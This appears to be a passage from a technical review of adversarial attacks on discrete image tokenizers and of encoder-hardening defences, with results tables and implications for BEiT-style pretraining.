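maximise Σ_i ‖h_i(x + δ) − h_i(x)‖²

Here h_i is the vector for token i before quantization. The formula doesn't include the codebook; the attack just pushes each vector far enough that it ends up in a different cell.

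They tested the attack on small classifiers built on three tokenizers: TiTok, FlexTok (which can vary the number of tokens per image) and UniTok (which combines eight codebooks). On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, it often did almost as much damage as an attack that used the labels and targeted the whole classifier, though it did less at small budgets.

The label-free attack can be much weaker than one that uses labels. FuseLIP, which matches images with text, receives its images as TiTok tokens. Its larger version classifies 93.6% of clean Imagenette images correctly. The label-free attack reduced this to 70.5% at a budget of 2/255 and 37.6% at 4/255, whereas AutoAttack, which uses labels, reduced it to 2.6% and 0%. But UniTok's accuracy on ImageNet, without any training on ImageNet labels, fell from 67.3% to 0% at 2/255 under either attack.

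An attacker can also steer the tokens towards those of a chosen image by minimising the distance to that image's vectors. Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered a photograph of a train this way, with a budget of 4/255, and a language model that takes UniTok's tokens as input captioned it as a panda in a zoo.

### When a changed token matters

An attack can change most of an image's tokens without fooling the model. At 2/255, the label-free attacks that failed to fool the larger FuseLIP still changed 118 of the 128 tokens on average, compared with 123 for the attacks that succeeded.

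Loughzali, Vaida and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Expose Path-Dependent Failures in Discrete Medical Image Tokenizers*, separated the two effects by comparing an attack that keeps pushing each vector after its token has changed with one whose objective doesn't reward pushing further. They tested LLaVA-Med, a model that answers questions about medical images, with input from MedITok, a medical tokenizer with UniTok's design. The questions were about the type of scan or the body part shown, and the percentages cover cases the model got right on clean images.

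| Perturbation | Tokens changed, 2/255 | Correct answers, 2/255 | Tokens changed, 8/255 | Correct answers, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 28% | 99% | 75% | 98% |
| Chosen, stops at the border | 99.5% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| Chosen, keeps pushing | 99% | 59% | 100% | 1% |

At 8/255 both chosen perturbations changed every token, but the one that kept pushing the vectors moved them almost twice as far and made nearly all the answers wrong. In the two-entry example, a vector that barely crosses the border gets token b, which usually represents something similar. A vector pushed much further ends up near entries for quite different content. The test used only 20 images from each of three datasets, but the gap between 98% and 1% is far too large to be chance.

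The damage also depends on the tokenizer and on the model that uses its output. Loughzali and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the quantized vectors to detect disease and measured their AUC, the chance that a diseased image gets a higher score than a healthy one. At 2/255, the attack that keeps pushing cut MedITok's AUC from 0.92 to 0.24. With VQ-16, a tokenizer with a single codebook, AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.84, although 98% of the tokens changed.

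In a different test, a separate classifier was run on images decoded from VQ-16's tokens, and an attack that used the labels reduced its AUC to 0.005. The linear classifiers on the quantized vectors kept an AUC of about 0.75 under this attack, but the attack did not target them, so they may be less robust than that figure suggests.

### Hardening the encoder

Bhagwatkar and colleagues turned their attack into a defence. They fine-tuned only the tokenizer's encoder, for one pass through ImageNet, to minimise

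average over images of max_δ Σ_i ‖h_i^new(x + δ) − h_i^old(x)‖²

This adversarial training needs no labels. It trains a new encoder to produce the same output for a perturbed image as the old encoder produces for the clean one. The codebook and every model that uses the tokens stay unchanged, so the new encoder can replace the old one directly.

For UniTok on ImageNet, under AutoAttack, the results were:

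| Training budget | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 4/255 | 66.9% | 31.9% | 10.5% |
| 8/255 | 58.3% | 40.3% | 23.6% |
| 12/255 | 50.4% | 36.5% | 25.6% |
| 16/255 | 42.3% | 32.1% | 23.6% |

Training at 4/255 barely lowers clean accuracy. Training at 8/255 lowers it by 9 points and adds 8 more points of robust accuracy at 2/255. Training beyond 12/255 makes both clean and robust accuracy worse. The drop in clean accuracy is smaller on Imagenette, where FuseLIP trained at 8/255 keeps 89.6% clean accuracy and 69.0% robust accuracy at 2/255.

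Adversarially training the encoder also makes larger systems more robust. With the encoder trained at 8/255, the language model built on UniTok correctly answered 47% of questions about images attacked at 2/255, up from 10%, while its score on clean images fell from 67% to 59%. Adversarially training a whole classifier, including the tokenizer, gave better results on Imagenette, but its tokenizer then did badly in FuseLIP, where clean accuracy on two image-and-text retrieval tasks was 32% and 15%, compared with about 60% on both for the encoder-only method.

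Small pixel changes can still alter a hardened encoder's tokens. The label-free attack changed no tokens for most of the hardened TiTok encoders, but AutoAttack at 4/255 cut the Imagenette accuracy of FuseLIP trained at 8/255 from 89.6% to 48.8%. FuseLIP receives the image only as tokens, so AutoAttack must have found token changes that the label-free attack missed.

Loughzali and colleagues tried a similar defence with much less success. At 8/255 it raised MedITok's AUC only from 0.10 to 0.13, and an attack that used the labels and worked through the defended tokenizer and its decoder reduced the AUC on decoded images to about zero for every tokenizer with a learned codebook. They fine-tuned on only 128 images, so these results are weak evidence about the method at full scale. Adding random noise to the pixels before tokenizing gave a much higher AUC of 0.83, but they report no attack designed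 to get around the noise.

### Tokenizers that resist ordinary damage

Work on watermark detection has produced the most direct fixes for token changes caused by ordinary image corruption. Jovanović and colleagues trained the decoder together with a copy of the encoder, so that the copy recovers the original codebook vectors even after the image is brightened or compressed. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found 26% of watermarks in images altered in these ways before this training, 45% after training on unaltered images, and 92% after training on altered ones. The generator keeps using the original encoder, so its vocabulary does not change.

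*ClusterMark* (Lukovnikov, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes a watermark less sensitive to token changes by sorting the codebook into 64 clusters of similar entries and building the watermark from clusters instead of individual tokens. For one generator, this raised the detector's AUC from 0.62 to 0.95 on blurred images and from 0.63 to 0.86 on noisy ones, without any training. This is good indirect evidence that ordinary image damage usually swaps a token for a similar one.

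In TokenSet, Geng and colleagues shuffle the tokens before decoding, which makes them steadier under small pixel changes as a side effect. No token can represent a fixed place in the image, and many come to depend on the whole image instead of one patch. *Image Tokenizer Needs Post-Training* (2025) swaps some tokens for near neighbours in the codebook during training. This teaches the decoder to cope with wrong tokens but doesn't stop pixel changes from causing them.

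### What this means for BEiT

A fine-tuned BEiT no longer contains a tokenizer for these attacks to target. The findings apply more directly to models that take tokens as input. SeiT's nearly unchanged accuracy under attack is harder to believe now that AutoAttack, also using approximate gradients across the quantization step, has reduced other token-based classifiers to nearly zero accuracy. Dr. ViT's gains on drawings must come from something other than strict invariance, because VQGAN's tokens change even under faint noise.

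Unstable tokens make BEiT's training targets noisy, because nearly identical patches can have different correct tokens. When such a patch is hidden, the visible patches usually don't reveal the detail that determines its token. The transformer can then do no better than split its probability between the two candidates, which gives a loss of about 0.69 nats when they are equally likely. This wastes some of the training signal but doesn't obviously encourage the transformer to learn fragile features. The exception would be fine texture that continues from a visible patch into a hidden one and helps predict which token is correct, because token prediction would then reward attention to detail it was meant to exclude.

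The tokenizers above don't include those used by BEiT or BEiT v2. BEiT uses DALL-E's tokenizer, which picks the entry with the highest score, so a token changes when another entry's score overtakes it. Its stability could differ from VQGAN's in either direction. BEiT v2's tokens come from the features of CLIP or DINO, so they most resemble the DINOv2 clusters, which suggests that they are fairly stable under noise. That stability may not hold under adversarial perturbations. UniTok, which learned from paired images and text much as CLIP did, fell to zero accuracy at 2/255.

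Hardening only the tokenizer's encoder would allow a test of whether stable targets produce a stable network. An experimenter could harden a tokenizer that assigns one token to each patch, pretrain one transformer on the original tokens and another on those from the hardened version, then fine-tune and attack both in the same way. Both tokenizers would use the same codebook, so a difference in robust accuracy would suggest that the stability of the targets caused it.
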